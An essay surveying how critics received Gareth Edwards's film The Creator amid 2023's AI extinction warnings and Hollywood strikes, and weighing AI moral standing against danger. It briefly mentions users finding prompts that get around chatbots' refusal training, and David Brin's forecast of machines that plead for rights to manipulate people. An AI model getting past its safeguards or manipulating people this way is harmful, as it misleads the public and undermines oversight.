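# Critics on The Creator and the AI debates of 2023

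## The film and the year it was released

*The Creator* is a 2023 American science fiction film by the British director Gareth Edwards, who wrote the script with Chris Weitz. It depicts a war in which an American-led West tries to wipe out artificial intelligence, and it portrays the machines as the more sympathetic side. 20th Century Studios, a Disney company, released it in North American cinemas on 29 September 2023. Four months earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a warning that AI could end humanity, and two days earlier, Hollywood's writers had gone back to work after a strike partly over AI. Edwards had begun the script in 2018, when people who read it could not see why anyone would object to AI.

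### The plot

In the film's alternate history, robotics advanced rapidly from the 1950s, and mechanical workers were everywhere by the end of the century. In 2055 a nuclear warhead explodes over Los Angeles and kills nearly a million people. The United States blames an AI that its own government built. It bans the technology, and most of the Western world joins it in pledging to eradicate AI before it drives humanity extinct.

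New Asia, a fictional state covering East, South and Southeast Asia, refuses to ban AI. Its people live alongside robots, including robot police and Buddhist monks. Some robots look like machines, while others, called simulants, have human faces, often copied from living people who donated their likeness. Only the machinery turning at the base of the skull distinguishes simulants from humans. The US military is hunting Nirmata, the unknown designer of New Asia's AI and the "creator" of the title. Its chief weapon is NOMAD, an orbital station that scans New Asia for targets and bombs them.

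Joshua Taylor (John David Washington) is an American sergeant who lost his parents, his brother, an arm and a leg to the Los Angeles blast. In 2065 he is living undercover in New Asia with his pregnant wife Maya (Gemma Chan), whom the army believes to be Nirmata's daughter. An American raid exposes him, and a NOMAD strike appears to kill her. Five years later Colonel Howell (Allison Janney) shows him evidence that Maya is alive and recruits him to find a new weapon that could bring NOMAD down. The weapon is a simulant in the form of a small girl (Madeleine Yuna Voyles) who can control other machines at a distance. Joshua calls her Alphie. His orders are to destroy her, but he goes on the run with her instead. Along the way he learns that Maya was Nirmata.

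The exchange that matters most to critics' later readings of the film comes after New Asian forces capture Joshua. Their leader Harun (Ken Watanabe), himself a simulant, tells him that the Los Angeles explosion was a human error that the Americans blamed on AI, and that the machines want only to live in peace with people. If he is right, the West has spent fifteen years fighting a war over its own mistake. But the audience has reason to doubt him, because he is a party to that war and is talking to a prisoner, and the film has so far presented the official version.

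At the end, Joshua and Alphie board NOMAD as an American general orders an all-out attack on the remaining AI bases. Joshua plants explosives, sends Alphie away in an escape pod and dies when the station blows up. Its missile guidance fails, which saves most of the bases. Alphie lands among crowds of robots who greet her as the new Nirmata.

### From script to release

Edwards got the idea on a four-day drive from Los Angeles to Iowa, after finishing *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016). He told the BFI in *Gareth Edwards on his futuristic AI war film The Creator* that he passed a factory with what looked like a Japanese logo and imagined a robot stepping outside and seeing sky and grass for the first time. He went to Thailand to write, visited a friend in Vietnam, and began picturing the war films he knew with robots in them. His film would bring science fiction to the paddy fields, reversing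 James Cameron's approach of putting the Vietnam War in space.

Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that he started writing in 2018, when AI was to him "like a distant dream, like flying cars or living on the moon" (*An AI nukes Hollywood in ‘The Creator’*, 2023). Jamie Graham dates Edwards's work with Weitz to 2020 in *Gareth Edwards says The Creator now "feels more like a documentary"* (2023). Filming began in Thailand on 17 January 2022 and finished on 30 May. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

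The story and the performances were on film before most of the public had ever talked to a chatbot, so *The Creator* cannot be a reply to the arguments of 2023. Edwards told Graham that the timing was "a total fluke". On his way to the set one morning, he had read a conversation with an AI that a Google employee had leaked, and the AI had seemed conscious to him. He concluded that he had been "an idiot" to set the film in 2070, and that 2024 would have done.

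### What had changed by September 2023

Two public statements did the most to put the end of humanity in the news that year. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. One of the letter's questions was whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000 people have signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve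 Wozniak.

The second is a single sentence, published on 30 May, that calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew attention mainly for its signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign.

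Neither text proposed what the West does in the film. The March letter said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and it looked forward to a "flourishing future with AI". The May statement named a danger but proposed no measures. Still, anyone who had read the headlines would recognise the opening of *The Creator*, in which people blame an AI for a nuclear explosion and governments act to prevent extinction. But the film goes on to treat those governments as the villains.

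Hollywood's dispute over AI in 2023 was about writers' work. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May. The day before, the WGA (2023) had listed its demands in a chart alongside the responses of the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The writers wanted three rules for work under their contract: AI may not write or rewrite scripts, nobody may use AI output as source material, and nobody may train AI on the writers' work. The studios rejected all three and offered "annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology".

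Nearly five months later, the writers had won most of what they asked for. According to the WGA's summary of the new contract, AI cannot write or rewrite scripts, and its output does not count as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. A company must tell a writer if any material it provides was generated by AI. It cannot make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to if the company consents. The two sides did not settle the use of writers' work to train AI, but the guild kept its right to argue that the practice is unlawful. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), writers could return to work from 27 September. *The Creator* opened that Friday.

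The actors were still on strike. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, had walked out on 14 July, and on AI it wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio makes a "digital replica" of a performer or substantially changes a voice, likeness or performance. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), dated 17 July, also said the studios wanted to scan a background actor, pay for half a day's labour, and then use the likeness for any purpose forever without consent. The studios called this a distortion. The AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), issued the next day, said their offer required a performer's written consent to make a replica, and fresh consent and payment for each later use, for background actors too. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, who agreed on the principle but disagreed about what the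 studios had offered. The union had also accused the studios of wanting to train AI on performances without consent or pay, and the AMPTP did not answer that charge.

Disney was one of the companies in the dispute with the actors, who were on strike over who may copy their faces. The film it was releasing shows people giving their faces to machines and presents this as a kindness. Because the strike kept the actors from promoting the film, Edwards did the publicity alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that he felt "like a groom in an empty church at my own wedding".

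### Edwards's own account

Edwards told the same story about the script in almost every interview he gave that autumn, including one with NPR's Mandalit del Barco, *He wrote this film before AI was a hot topic*. He said the studio's main note was "why would we ban AI?", since AI was such a positive thing, so the writers had to invent a reason. He told Den of Geek, in *The Creator Wants Us to Consider a Happier Future With AI* (2023), that they "worked really hard in the first 10 minutes" to establish why AI might be bad. By 2023 he thought that work was unnecessary, because people came into the cinema already hating AI and watched "with their arms crossed".

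Edwards told the BFI that the new mood had given the film a "strange power". His reasoning was that Joshua, the hero, also starts out hating AI, so a hostile audience has as far to move as he does. But Edwards was relying on impressions of how hostile audiences were, one of them from a publicity stunt in which actors dressed as simulants sat in the crowd at an American football game. He told Fay Watson, in *Gareth Edwards’ new sci-fi epic The Creator* (2023), that the response was "very aggressive". Better support comes from a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May, in which 61% of Americans said they believed AI threatened humanity's future.

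Edwards was mostly consistent about what the machines stood for. He told del Barco that he had used robots and AI as a metaphor for "the other", meaning people we fear and reject because they are different. He told the Los Angeles Times more bluntly that the AI in the film "was real people", a group he could have given any nationality and happened to label AI. He did not tell his extras which of them would become robots in post-production, because he wanted the robots to behave as if they thought themselves as normal as anyone else. He said that the humans became the villains once he looked at the war from the robots' side.

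But he also said, often alongside this, that AI had become more than a metaphor. He told Graham that once a story has AI in it, you quickly start to ask whether they are real, how you would ever know, and whether they want to be turned off. He described Joshua's dilemma to Watson as whether switching Alphie off would be murder or "just like closing a laptop". He told del Barco that experiments on empathy had inspired him, and her report gives the example of the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who had groups of people name toy robot dinosaurs and play with them for most of an hour, then handed them a hammer, a hatchet and a knife. They could not bring themselves to use the tools on the robots. One man volunteered to take a hatchet to his only after Darling threatened to destroy them all.

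These two intentions conflict. If the simulants are people in all but name, the laptop question is answered before the film begins, and *The Creator* offers little insight into real AI. If the question is open, the audience needs some reason to think that the simulants feel anything. Darling's experiment does not provide one, because it shows how readily people feel for a thing that looks alive, not whether the thing itself feels. Edwards never chose between the two intentions, and his critics were divided between them too.

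He called himself an optimist about AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that electricity, computers and the internet had all frightened people, but nobody would now go back to living without them. He doubted that a sentient AI would hate its makers. He also thought the guilds were making "a fair ask" because they wanted consent and compensation, not a ban on AI. That describes the actors' position well, but the writers had gone further and demanded outright bans on some uses, most of which they won.

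Edwards had visited senior people at technology companies and found them hopeful, but none was completely sure. He compared the situation to a game of Russian roulette in which five of the bullets win you the lottery and the sixth kills you, and added that the companies looked set to play anyway. He probably did not mean this as an estimate, but a one-in-six chance of death would have alarmed many signatories of the extinction statement. The comparison shows that he and the signatories differed less about whether the danger was real than about how to feel about it. He also admitted that if he were writing the film in 2023 it would be "quite a different situation".

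Edwards's views have changed little since. In an interview with Film Stories, *The Creator* (2025), he recalled that the ending had scared some people who saw it in the edit suite, and that they asked whether he was saying AI would take over. He said it was about a child who has not learned to hate winning out over prejudice. He expected things to work out with real AI, but noted that humans quite often walk off cliffs, "so I'd say we've got to keep our eye on it". He later endorsed generative AI as a filmmaker's tool at an Amazon event in Culver City, which BANG Premier's *Gareth Edwards 'excited' about AI's impact on movies* (2026) dates to 28 May 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘Star Wars’ and ‘Jurassic World’ Director Gareth Edwards Is All for AI*, he said there that anyone who claims to know exactly what the next five years will bring is "just a liar".

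### Reception

Critics generally liked the film, but not strongly. On Rotten Tomatoes, 67% of 323 reviews are positive. Its average score on Metacritic is 63 out of 100, based on 54 reviews. The Rotten Tomatoes summary calls the film "visually stunning" but says it "lacks substance", and many reviews mainly make the same two judgments, with different emphasis. Claudia Puig, on the radio programme *FilmWeek*, liked "mostly the visuals" and thought the story derivative.

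Critics largely agreed about the film's images but disagreed about its ideas, particularly about whether a film released during the AI debates of 2023 should have taken AI's side.

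## Critics who welcomed the film's sympathy for AI

The technology magazine WIRED gave the fullest defence of the film's sympathies. Its reviewer argued that James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), about machines bent on exterminating humanity, gave a worthwhile warning because few people feared AI when it came out. By 2023 the fear was common, so the reviewer thought a film that imagined kind machines was more useful.

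This is a claim about what audiences need, and it could be right even if *The Creator* is a very poor forecast. The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May supports the premise that fear was common, but it does not show that the fear was excessive. The fear may be justified, in which case a hopeful film is of little use.

WIRED's reviewer also connected the film with the "robot empathy crisis", an idea from the science fiction author and astrophysicist David Brin. In *Soon, Humanity Won't Be Alone in the Universe*, Brin (2022) recalled predicting at an IBM event in 2017 that within five years some program would claim to be an individual with a mind. He wrote this after Blake Lemoine, a Google researcher, declared the company's language model LaMDA sentient. Brin expected later programs to appear on screen as children or young women and to beg for rights or money. He thought they would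 win support whether or not anything conscious was "under the hood".

Alphie fits that description uncomfortably well. She is a weapon with a child's face, and KPBS's *'The Creator' wants us to embrace AI* (2023) calls her Edwards's "not-so-secret weapon in wringing tears". Brin meant his prediction partly as a warning about manipulation. At a conference that VentureBeat covered, he described machines that "sob and demand their rights" and explained why he thought resistance would fail. If such a machine fooled 40% of people, its operators could study the reactions of the other 60%, learn why it failed to fool them, and fix the problem.

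But Brin promised to keep an open mind when machines asked for rights, and he thought Hollywood had done good by teaching audiences for a century to distrust authority and root for the underdog. He wanted people to settle some questions first, including whether an entity should have the vote if it can make endless copies of itself, and what would stop very powerful minds from gathering power, as human lords always did. These questions are awkward for a film whose heroine can command other machines at a distance.

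The WIRED review also argued that cruelty to a robot harms the person who commits it. Immanuel Kant argued similarly that someone who is cruel to a dog becomes harder towards people. The argument doesn't depend on whether robots can feel, a question that Edwards left open. It does need evidence that people carry the habit over from machines to each other, and many people swear at printers without treating other people worse. It also covers only how people treat robots, so a soldier in the film could accept all of it and still want AI banned, as long as the machines were switched off without cruelty.

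WIRED's reviewer had serious reservations too, and found the film's hope close to Pollyannaish. The reviewer objected that mass surveillance would defeat a rebellion like New Asia's. KPBS's critic similarly complained that Joshua and Alphie travel about freely "even with their faces plastered everywhere", and Alan Boyle (2023), on his site Cosmic Log, pointed out that the film's AIs show no sign of being able to link up or to tap a surveillance network to find Joshua. WIRED's reviewer also objected that a hostile AI would not fight a conventional war, with troops, vehicles and a front line. Edwards could answer that his machines are not hostile, but then an audience can learn nothing about hostile machines from how his behave in battle.

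The WIRED reviewer's remaining complaint was that the film leaves out the human labour behind AI. Real systems depend on large numbers of people who label data and check outputs, often for low pay. This objection is more damaging than the military ones because it concerns where the audience's sympathy goes. Viewers can leave caring about the machines without having thought about the people who make them work. The film briefly shows Cambodian factory workers making robot bodies, but *A glimpse of a better world through artificial intelligence in 'The Creator'* (2023), a student review in The Duke Chronicle, listed the shot among the film's hopeful images of humans and AI working together.

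### What critics meant by "timely"

Admiring reviewers often praised the film's timing, and Rotten Tomatoes used the word "timely" in its summary of the reviews. The praise covered three independent claims: that AI was in the news, that sympathy for machines was a useful corrective to public fear, and that the film was right about AI.

Many reviewers said the film was timely, which commits them to very little. The List's *The Creator film review* said it "could hardly have arrived at a more pertinent time", because worries about AI's destructive potential were making headlines. Peter Gietl loved the film and praised its "intelligent questions" in Blaze Media's *'The Creator' soars as a film*, but he was not reassured about AI. He called it one of the most awesome tools people will ever make and ended by wondering whether it would be the last.

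Other critics supported WIRED's claim that the film was a corrective, though WIRED itself had reservations. The A.V. Club's *The Creator review* said the film offered "a more expansive and inclusive perspective" than the usual dystopias. The Arts Desk's *The Creator review* called the real debate about AI "fearmongering" and found New Asia more inclusive and optimistic than anything in that debate, but thought the script "not that good". Farnor (2023), in *VOD film review*, called it a "masterstroke" to apply the familiar story of underdogs resisting an invader to AI after decades of anti-technology feeling. KPBS's critic found it "almost daring" to show machines as more compassionate than people at a time of such worry.

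Jim Slotek's review for Original-Cin (2023) placed this reversal in film history. He argued that Hollywood has treated AI much as it treated aliens. Invasion films were later joined by films like *E.T.*, *Starman* and *Arrival*, in which humans might be the monsters, but from HAL 9000 to the Terminator the expectation remained that a creation smarter than its makers would go rogue. Slotek described how Edwards sets up that story and then reverses it. NOMAD first appears as humanity's defender but comes to look like the Death Star, and the blast in Los Angeles could be "a Pearl Harbor or a Reichstag Fire", an attack or a pretext.

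The comparison with aliens describes the genre well, but a film that makes people too trusting of aliens does no harm, because no company is building them. Slotek made no prediction about AI, and his verdict that the film is "more about us than about The Other" is a reason not to read it as a lesson about machines at all.

The reversal was also less new than some of its admirers thought. Leila Latif, in Little White Lies' *The Creator review* (2023), named *Blade Runner*, *Avatar* and *District 9* as earlier science fiction with human villains, and *Blade Runner* is also about artificial people. The A.V. Club's critic traced a debt to Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), and Brin praised *Her* for showing people and machines getting along. Audiences in 2023 had seldom seen sympathetic machines at the centre of a war film on this scale, but that is a smaller novelty than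 the reversal itself would have been.

Unusually, Latif liked the film's sympathy for AI while admitting that its timing was not "the most fabulous". She had gone in afraid that it would be propaganda for "our future A.I. overlords" and came out joking that she looked forward to embracing them. People turn against their own species quite easily, she said, and many, herself included, had spent that summer cheering on the orcas that were attacking humans. She could picture a near future in which a descendant of ChatGPT gave people "better vibes" than politicians and the military did. But she is describing distrust of human leaders, which is not in itself a reason to trust AI.

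Two British critics liked the film for holding people responsible rather than technology. Kyla Rushman, reviewing it for Physics World (2023), found the simulants more human than most of the human characters and took its message to be that we cannot blame technology for the world's problems. The Independent's *The Creator review* described the issue as whether we shift blame onto technology and away from "the people who wield it", and called it "extremely prescient".

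That advice is sensible for tools but fits the simulants badly, because nobody uses Harun as a tool. If he is a person, he can be guilty or innocent in his own right, and if he is a tool, the Americans are destroying equipment. Rushman praised the simulants' humanity but also classed them as technology, and it is hard to see how she could hold both views.

### Critics who thought the film was right about AI

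Fewer reviewers went further and said the film was right about AI. The critic for the libertarian magazine *Reason* called it "pro-AI, pro-freedom, and anti-imperialist" and found its release date ironic. Striking writers had just won limits on AI, which they saw as a threat to their livelihoods, and Hollywood had spent years retelling *Frankenstein* with killer computers. Yet the first big production to open after the strike stood "defiantly in opposition to this technophobic outlook".

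Reason's critic called the film's big ideas "simplistic at best" and its parallels with class, labour and immigration "half-baked". The critic thought the ideas amounted to a vague sense that freedom is good, that American military adventures end badly, and "that sentient AI has moral worth". But the critic added that this was "also not wrong" and told the "Writer's Guild" to "take note".

The closing jab is misdirected, because the writers were striking to protect their credit and pay from studios with a text generator, not to oppose sentient machines. A screenwriter could believe in the rights of sentient AI and still have joined the picket line. The critic's stronger point is that if a machine can feel, how we treat it matters. But that claim is conditional, and most people who worry about AI could accept it.

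The Duke Chronicle's reviewer took the argument furthest, calling cinema's warnings about AI "overdone and honestly quite outdated". The reviewer described being "shaken; terrified, even" by a scene in which a villager tells the soldiers that AI is evolution and cannot be beaten, but this fear faded as the film showed people and robots mourning and worshipping together. This led the reviewer to conclude that people should not fear AI, that it would improve medicine, education and even war, and that people should be open to artificial beings as full members of society.

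The reviewer conceded that disaster was "still very much in the cards", but the review's reasoning does not hold up. New drugs and better climate models are reasons to want useful software, but they have no bearing on whether to admit machines as citizens. The reviewer also called the transition to AI "inevitable" and then said it would come through each person's informed choice, but people have no choice if they cannot refuse. The reviewer's evidence for peaceful coexistence is a series of shots that Edwards composed to look peaceful. The review is good evidence that the film can change how a viewer feels, as WIRED's reviewer wanted it to, but it is not evidence about AI itself.

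People who worked on AI were less persuaded. Boyle had asked a small panel to rate the film from 1 to 10 for its relevance to current AI. Ranjay Krishna, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave it 1, mainly because every AI in the film has its own body and no connection to the others. The designer and researcher Cathy Yuan also gave it 1. Boyle gave it 5 because he thought it could start a deep discussion. His score is compatible with Krishna's, since he was judging how topical the film was, while Krishna was judging its accuracy.

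### Moral standing and danger

Even if Reason's critic is right that a sentient machine would have moral worth, it doesn't follow that we should fear AI less. A being's moral standing determines what we owe it, while the danger it poses depends on what it wants and what it can do. Humans have full moral standing, and they have built nuclear weapons. A machine could be lethal without feeling anything, or harmless even if it suffered terribly.

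Moral standing might even add to the danger. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a philosophical review, sets out two claims that many people would find reasonable: any entity that can deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon be able to do so. Together these claims have radical implications, especially if the systems are numerous and "possess interests at odds with ours". People could then owe equal treatment to a large population whose aims were incompatible with their own, and switching it off would be a grave wrong.

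AI developers have since taken up the question and disagree about it. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count. Since 12 November the company has also forbidden users "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Elgan (2026) reports in *Is AI conscious?* that this rule is meant only for extreme cases. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman attacks the constitution in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He denies that AIs feel anything and argues that granting them rights would make them much harder to control.

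*The Creator* portrays its machines as having moral standing, and makes them seem safe by also making them kind. KPBS's critic accurately summed up the film's reasoning: the AIs are more compassionate than humans "and therefore not to be feared". Compassion would be a reason to fear them less, but it doesn't follow from sentience, and the screenwriters added it as a separate assumption. Edwards defended that assumption in an interview with Den of Geek, arguing that people would be like parents or gods to a sentient AI, which would know who had made it. But that knowledge wouldn't ensure compassion, since many children know who their parents are and still resent them.

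The Bulwark's *‘The Creator’ Review* notes that the robots love and pray, "and yet they lack the very human desire for vengeance", so their kindness makes them seem less human just when they are supposed to be proving their sentience. If New Asia's machines are as human as their admirers say, some of them should hate the people responsible for fifteen years of war, and an audience should be afraid of what they might do. Machines that cannot hate are safer than humans, but they are also less like us than the film's premise requires.

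The plot comes close to making a better argument for fearing AI less. The Americans' fear creates much of the danger they are afraid of, since Alphie is a weapon against NOMAD, which exists because of the war. If machines could feel and started out peaceful, attacking them might be the surest way to make them enemies. But the argument depends on the machines having started out peaceful, and the film's main support for that is Harun's account of the Los Angeles explosion. KPBS's critic, who liked the film's plea for tolerance, complained that the question of who set off the bomb is "tossed aside and never revisited or verified".

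## Critics who found the film naive or badly timed

Critics who disliked the film's sympathy for AI had two objections. Some thought it gave people false comfort about a dangerous technology. Others thought it was a poor time to ask audiences to side with the machines, because Hollywood's writers and actors had spent months on strike, partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI. The second objection doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

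### The propaganda charge

The harshest review, We Are Movie Geeks's *The Creator* (2023), gave the film 1.5 stars out of 4 and called it "coldly manipulative propaganda".

The reviewer noticed that the film's characters mostly call the machines "AI" rather than robots or androids, as other films would, and took this to mean that Edwards had a message about AI. Yet the machines behave like the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, whose programming stops them from harming people. Real AI has no such programming and, according to the reviewer, experts say nobody can build it in. So viewers see harmless robots called "AI" and leave the cinema thinking better of a technology that has little in common with them. AI industry leaders were warning at the time of a threat to humanity's existence, and the reviewer doubted that audiences needed a heroic story about good AI beating bad people.

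Several details in the film support this reading. People in New Asia repeatedly say that the machines have only ever been kind to them. Some of the robots are Buddhist monks, which the reviewer considered a distraction because nobody worries that AI will replace monks. New Asia also seems to have fewer humans as the film goes on, until almost everyone on screen is a machine. This last observation is a good one because Edwards presents New Asia as a place where people and machines live together, yet the people have mostly disappeared by the time the machines are celebrating. The reviewer connected this with a line about modern humans wiping out the Neanderthals, which sounds rather like a forecast because a villager in the film calls AI "evolution".

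The reviewer shows that the film gives imaginary machines the name of a real technology and strongly encourages viewers to like them. But calling the film "propaganda" also implies that somebody meant to change people's minds about AI, and usually that they succeeded.

The reviewer wrote that there "has to be an intention behind" the label and wondered who had paid for the film. New Regency, an ordinary film company, had signed Edwards in 2019, when he still saw AI as a "fairy-tale device". The studio did ask why anyone would ban AI, but the writers responded by having the world blame an AI for a nuclear attack on Los Angeles, a detail that propagandists would be unlikely to add.

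The audience at the We Are Movie Geeks reviewer's screening cheered at the end, which shows that people wanted Alphie to win. It doesn't show that the film changed their view of AI, since audiences also cheer for thieves in heist films without coming to approve of theft. The Duke Chronicle's student critic is better evidence, having been frightened of AI in the middle of the film and decided by the end that people should not fear it. The film can evidently affect a viewer in the way the We Are Movie Geeks reviewer feared, but one student's reaction doesn't show how often that happens, and many critics came out more annoyed than persuaded.

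IGN's *The Creator Review* made a similar accusation as a joke. Its critic asked whether Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, had written the script, and suggested that people might look back on the film as "preemptive propaganda for the algorithmic world to come". The more modest complaint behind the joke was that Edwards takes the machines' right to exist as given, which put the film out of step with audiences anxious about AI and how quickly institutions were adopting it. The critic left open whether Edwards was behind the times or ahead of them.

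### Whether the machines are harmless

The film is vague about whether New Asia's machines are safe. Harun says simulants are not programmed to harm humans. In *'The Creator' is a visual miracle, shot with a poet's eye*, Peter Travers (2023) asked what viewers should make of this and complained that the film "frustratingly dodges answers".

"Not programmed to harm humans" is different from "programmed not to harm humans", which would be a safeguard like Asimov's. ChatGPT already wasn't programmed to harm humans, but that had reassured few of the people who signed the extinction warnings, because much of what they feared was unintended harm. Harun's machines plainly lack Asimov's safeguard too. New Asia's police fatally wound Joshua's friend Drew, and Harun himself kills Colonel Howell. They have their reasons, but they still harm humans. The We Are Movie Geeks reviewer was therefore wrong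 to say that the film's robots follow Asimov's rules, though the mistake is understandable because Edwards makes the robots so lovable that it is easy to forget they fight back.

Real AI still has no such guarantee. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found prompts that get around the training.

Harun's other claim, that the Los Angeles explosion was a human error, has a similar weakness. The Objective Standard's *The Creator, Directed by Gareth Edwards* describes it as a coding error, and its critic complained that the ban on AI is hard to judge because viewers never learn whether the story is true or whether the American government knows. The critic is right, but the story might not help the machines' case much even if it were true. If a mistake in an AI's code can set off a nuclear warhead over a city, then an AI killed nearly a million people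 without wanting to. Harun is defending the machines against blame, but people can worry about AI accidents without blaming the AI. After such an accident, a government would have good reason to keep AI away from warheads, though not to bomb robot monks in another country.

Edwards did not expect real AI to be harmless either. He told the Los Angeles Times he was sure there would be deaths, and compared them with the 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, which people accept because cars are so useful. He thought it would take something "absolutely horrific on a Sept. 11 level" to make anyone think twice. His own film opens with an explosion far deadlier than that, and the governments that think twice about AI afterwards are the villains. The comparison with cars also doesn't address the extinction warnings. Road deaths come a few at a time, so people can pass a seat belt law after the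 first thousand, but no one could respond after an extinction.

Other critics might have accepted a film in favour of AI if it had argued its case. The reviewer for The Observer, the student newspaper of Notre Dame and Saint Mary's, respected the "audacity" of taking AI's side at a time of valid concern, but thought the film had too little insight into AI to justify it. The Brown Daily Herald's *'The Creator' does little to inspire interest* (2023) complains that the film never deals with how frightening Alphie's power ought to be and just presents her as someone to sympathise with.

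MaryAnn Johanson, in *The Creator movie review* (2023), wrote that the plot "makes no attempt to grapple with AI's potential" and instead uses the robots as a metaphor for bigotry. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the film is propaganda, because a film that makes no point about AI can hardly mislead viewers about it unless they assume it is about AI, as many were bound to by September 2023.

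Alan Boyle's panel, whose verdicts GeekWire also published, found almost nothing in the film plausible. Ranjay Krishna gave it 1 out of 10 for its picture of the technology and its sense of where AI is heading and "what kinds of problems we think about". Krishna was also puzzled by the hardware, which jumps from cathode-ray monitors and computer mice to augmented reality. Cathy Yuan called the film beautiful but "clumsy" in its treatment of technology, plot and character, and said that the machines should have been able to communicate without talking. GeekWire's Kurt Schlosser gave it 2 or 3, saying that Amazon's robots were going to break out of the warehouse. Schlosser had hoped for stranger technology, given how fast AI was moving in 2023. The panelists liked the film better as entertainment, for which Krishna gave it 7.

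Krishna and Yuan did not say whether the film's errors make AI look more or less dangerous. They probably make it look less dangerous, because separate machines that have to talk to each other are easier to fight, and easier to love, than a network whose members share everything they learn. If real AI turns out to be more like the network, Krishna and Yuan's criticism gives the We Are Movie Geeks reviewer some support, though they were not looking for propaganda.

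### Donated faces and the strikes

The second objection was about jobs. In *The Creator*, robots have taken on all sorts of human work, and the film presents this as acceptable, but Hollywood's writers and actors were much less comfortable with the idea.

In the film, people donate their likenesses so that robots can look more human. Sammie Purcell of Rough Draft Atlanta found this "eerily similar" to the actors' fear that studios would scan background performers and reuse their faces later.

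The film's donors are volunteers, whereas the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, thought its members would not be. But the union also cared about what happens after the scan. One New Asian man in the film has given his face to several simulants, and other simulants have Maya's face while she lies in a coma. No one in the film mentions any terms. Donors apparently agree once and can then be copied forever, which is close to what the union accused the studios of wanting, though the studios said their offer was stricter.

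Purcell admitted that the timing might be influencing this view of the film, and that "maybe this is my paranoia talking". But the point about likenesses would hold in any year, and the strike only made it easier to notice.

HuffPost called *The Creator* "the pro-AI movie we don't need right now", according to Slashdot's *Could 'The Creator' Change Hollywood Forever?* (2023), which also quotes HuffPost's praise for the film as one of the year's most astonishing in its genre. WIRED's reviewer started from the same public fear of AI but decided that a hopeful film was what people needed. The two critics may have had different people in mind, since a hopeful story could help someone who is vaguely afraid of robots but does nothing for a writer whose employer wants a cheaper script. Digital Trends said the film was coming "at both the worst and best possible time".

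### The joke about who wrote it

Several critics joked that an AI could have written the script, but they did not all mean the same thing. Justin Chang's joke, in *Did AI Write This Film?* (2023), was partly about motive. Chang called the film a "sincere but soggy plea for human-robot harmony", which is what an AI might write if it wanted people to like it. IGN's line about Skynet is the same kind of joke.

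Newsday's critic called *The Creator* "exactly the kind of movie an A.I. would write" and said this was more than an easy wisecrack, because the film was made by taking in dozens of classics and remixing them. MovieManifesto's reviewer credited Edwards and Weitz with inventing their own characters and their own future, but still thought the result felt recycled.

But Newsday's critic also said that almost every film comes about like this. If so, the comparison cannot explain what is wrong with *The Creator*, because it also applies to films the critic admires. The real complaint was that the film "never fully comes to life", a fault also found in films written long before AI could help.

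The joke is literally false, because Edwards finished filming months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was also awkward that week, because the writers had just won a contract that stops studios from treating a text generator as a writer, and the critics were suggesting that nobody could tell the two apart.

Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that he had pasted the opening of his screenplay into ChatGPT and asked what happened in the film. It gave four possibilities, one of which he called "spot-on". He did not know whether this meant that ChatGPT was brilliant or that he was a terrible writer. It may mean neither, since the plot is familiar and ChatGPT had four guesses.

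### Edwards on AI in filmmaking

Edwards came close to saying that he wanted more AI in the entertainment industry, although Looper's *Why The Creator Bombed At The Box Office* (2023) said nobody was claiming this. He thought the guilds' request for consent and compensation was fair, but he also thought something was wrong with an industry in which a film costs $200 million to $300 million. He told the Los Angeles Times of his "secret hope" that AI would let people make anything they could imagine for far less money, so that filmmakers could take more risks. He thought the electric guitar had done the same for teenagers in garages. He also argued that AI films would threaten no one if they were "mediocre rubbish", and that everyone would want to see them if they were phenomenal.

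He left out the case that worried the writers, that a studio might use mediocre AI work because it is cheap, then pay a writer less to fix it than it would have paid for an original script. The WGA's rule that AI output does not count as source material guarded against this. Even a phenomenal AI film would raise the question of whom to pay for the work the AI had learned from, which the new contract did not settle.

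*The Creator* is a better argument for making films cheaply than for AI. Edwards made it for $80 million and estimated that it would normally have cost $300 million. He saved the money by taking small crews to real places and adding the effects after finishing the edit. Travers thought this made the film's "own valid case for AI", but the method relied on location shooting and visual effects artists. IndieWire's critic, whom Slashdot quotes at length, understood this better and enjoyed the irony that a film so cheerful about AI replacing humanity had given hope to people who want blockbusters made by hand.

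Edwards asked an AI music company for a soundtrack in the style of Hans Zimmer, one of Hollywood's best-known composers, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Disney director tried—and failed—to use an AI Hans Zimmer* (2023). He considered releasing it under an invented name and revealing the trick afterwards. He rated the result 7 out of 10, but said that people go to Zimmer for a 10, and hired Zimmer himself. Filmtracks, a site that reviews film scores, called the revelation "completely tone-deaf" at a time when artists were on strike over fears that AI would replace them.

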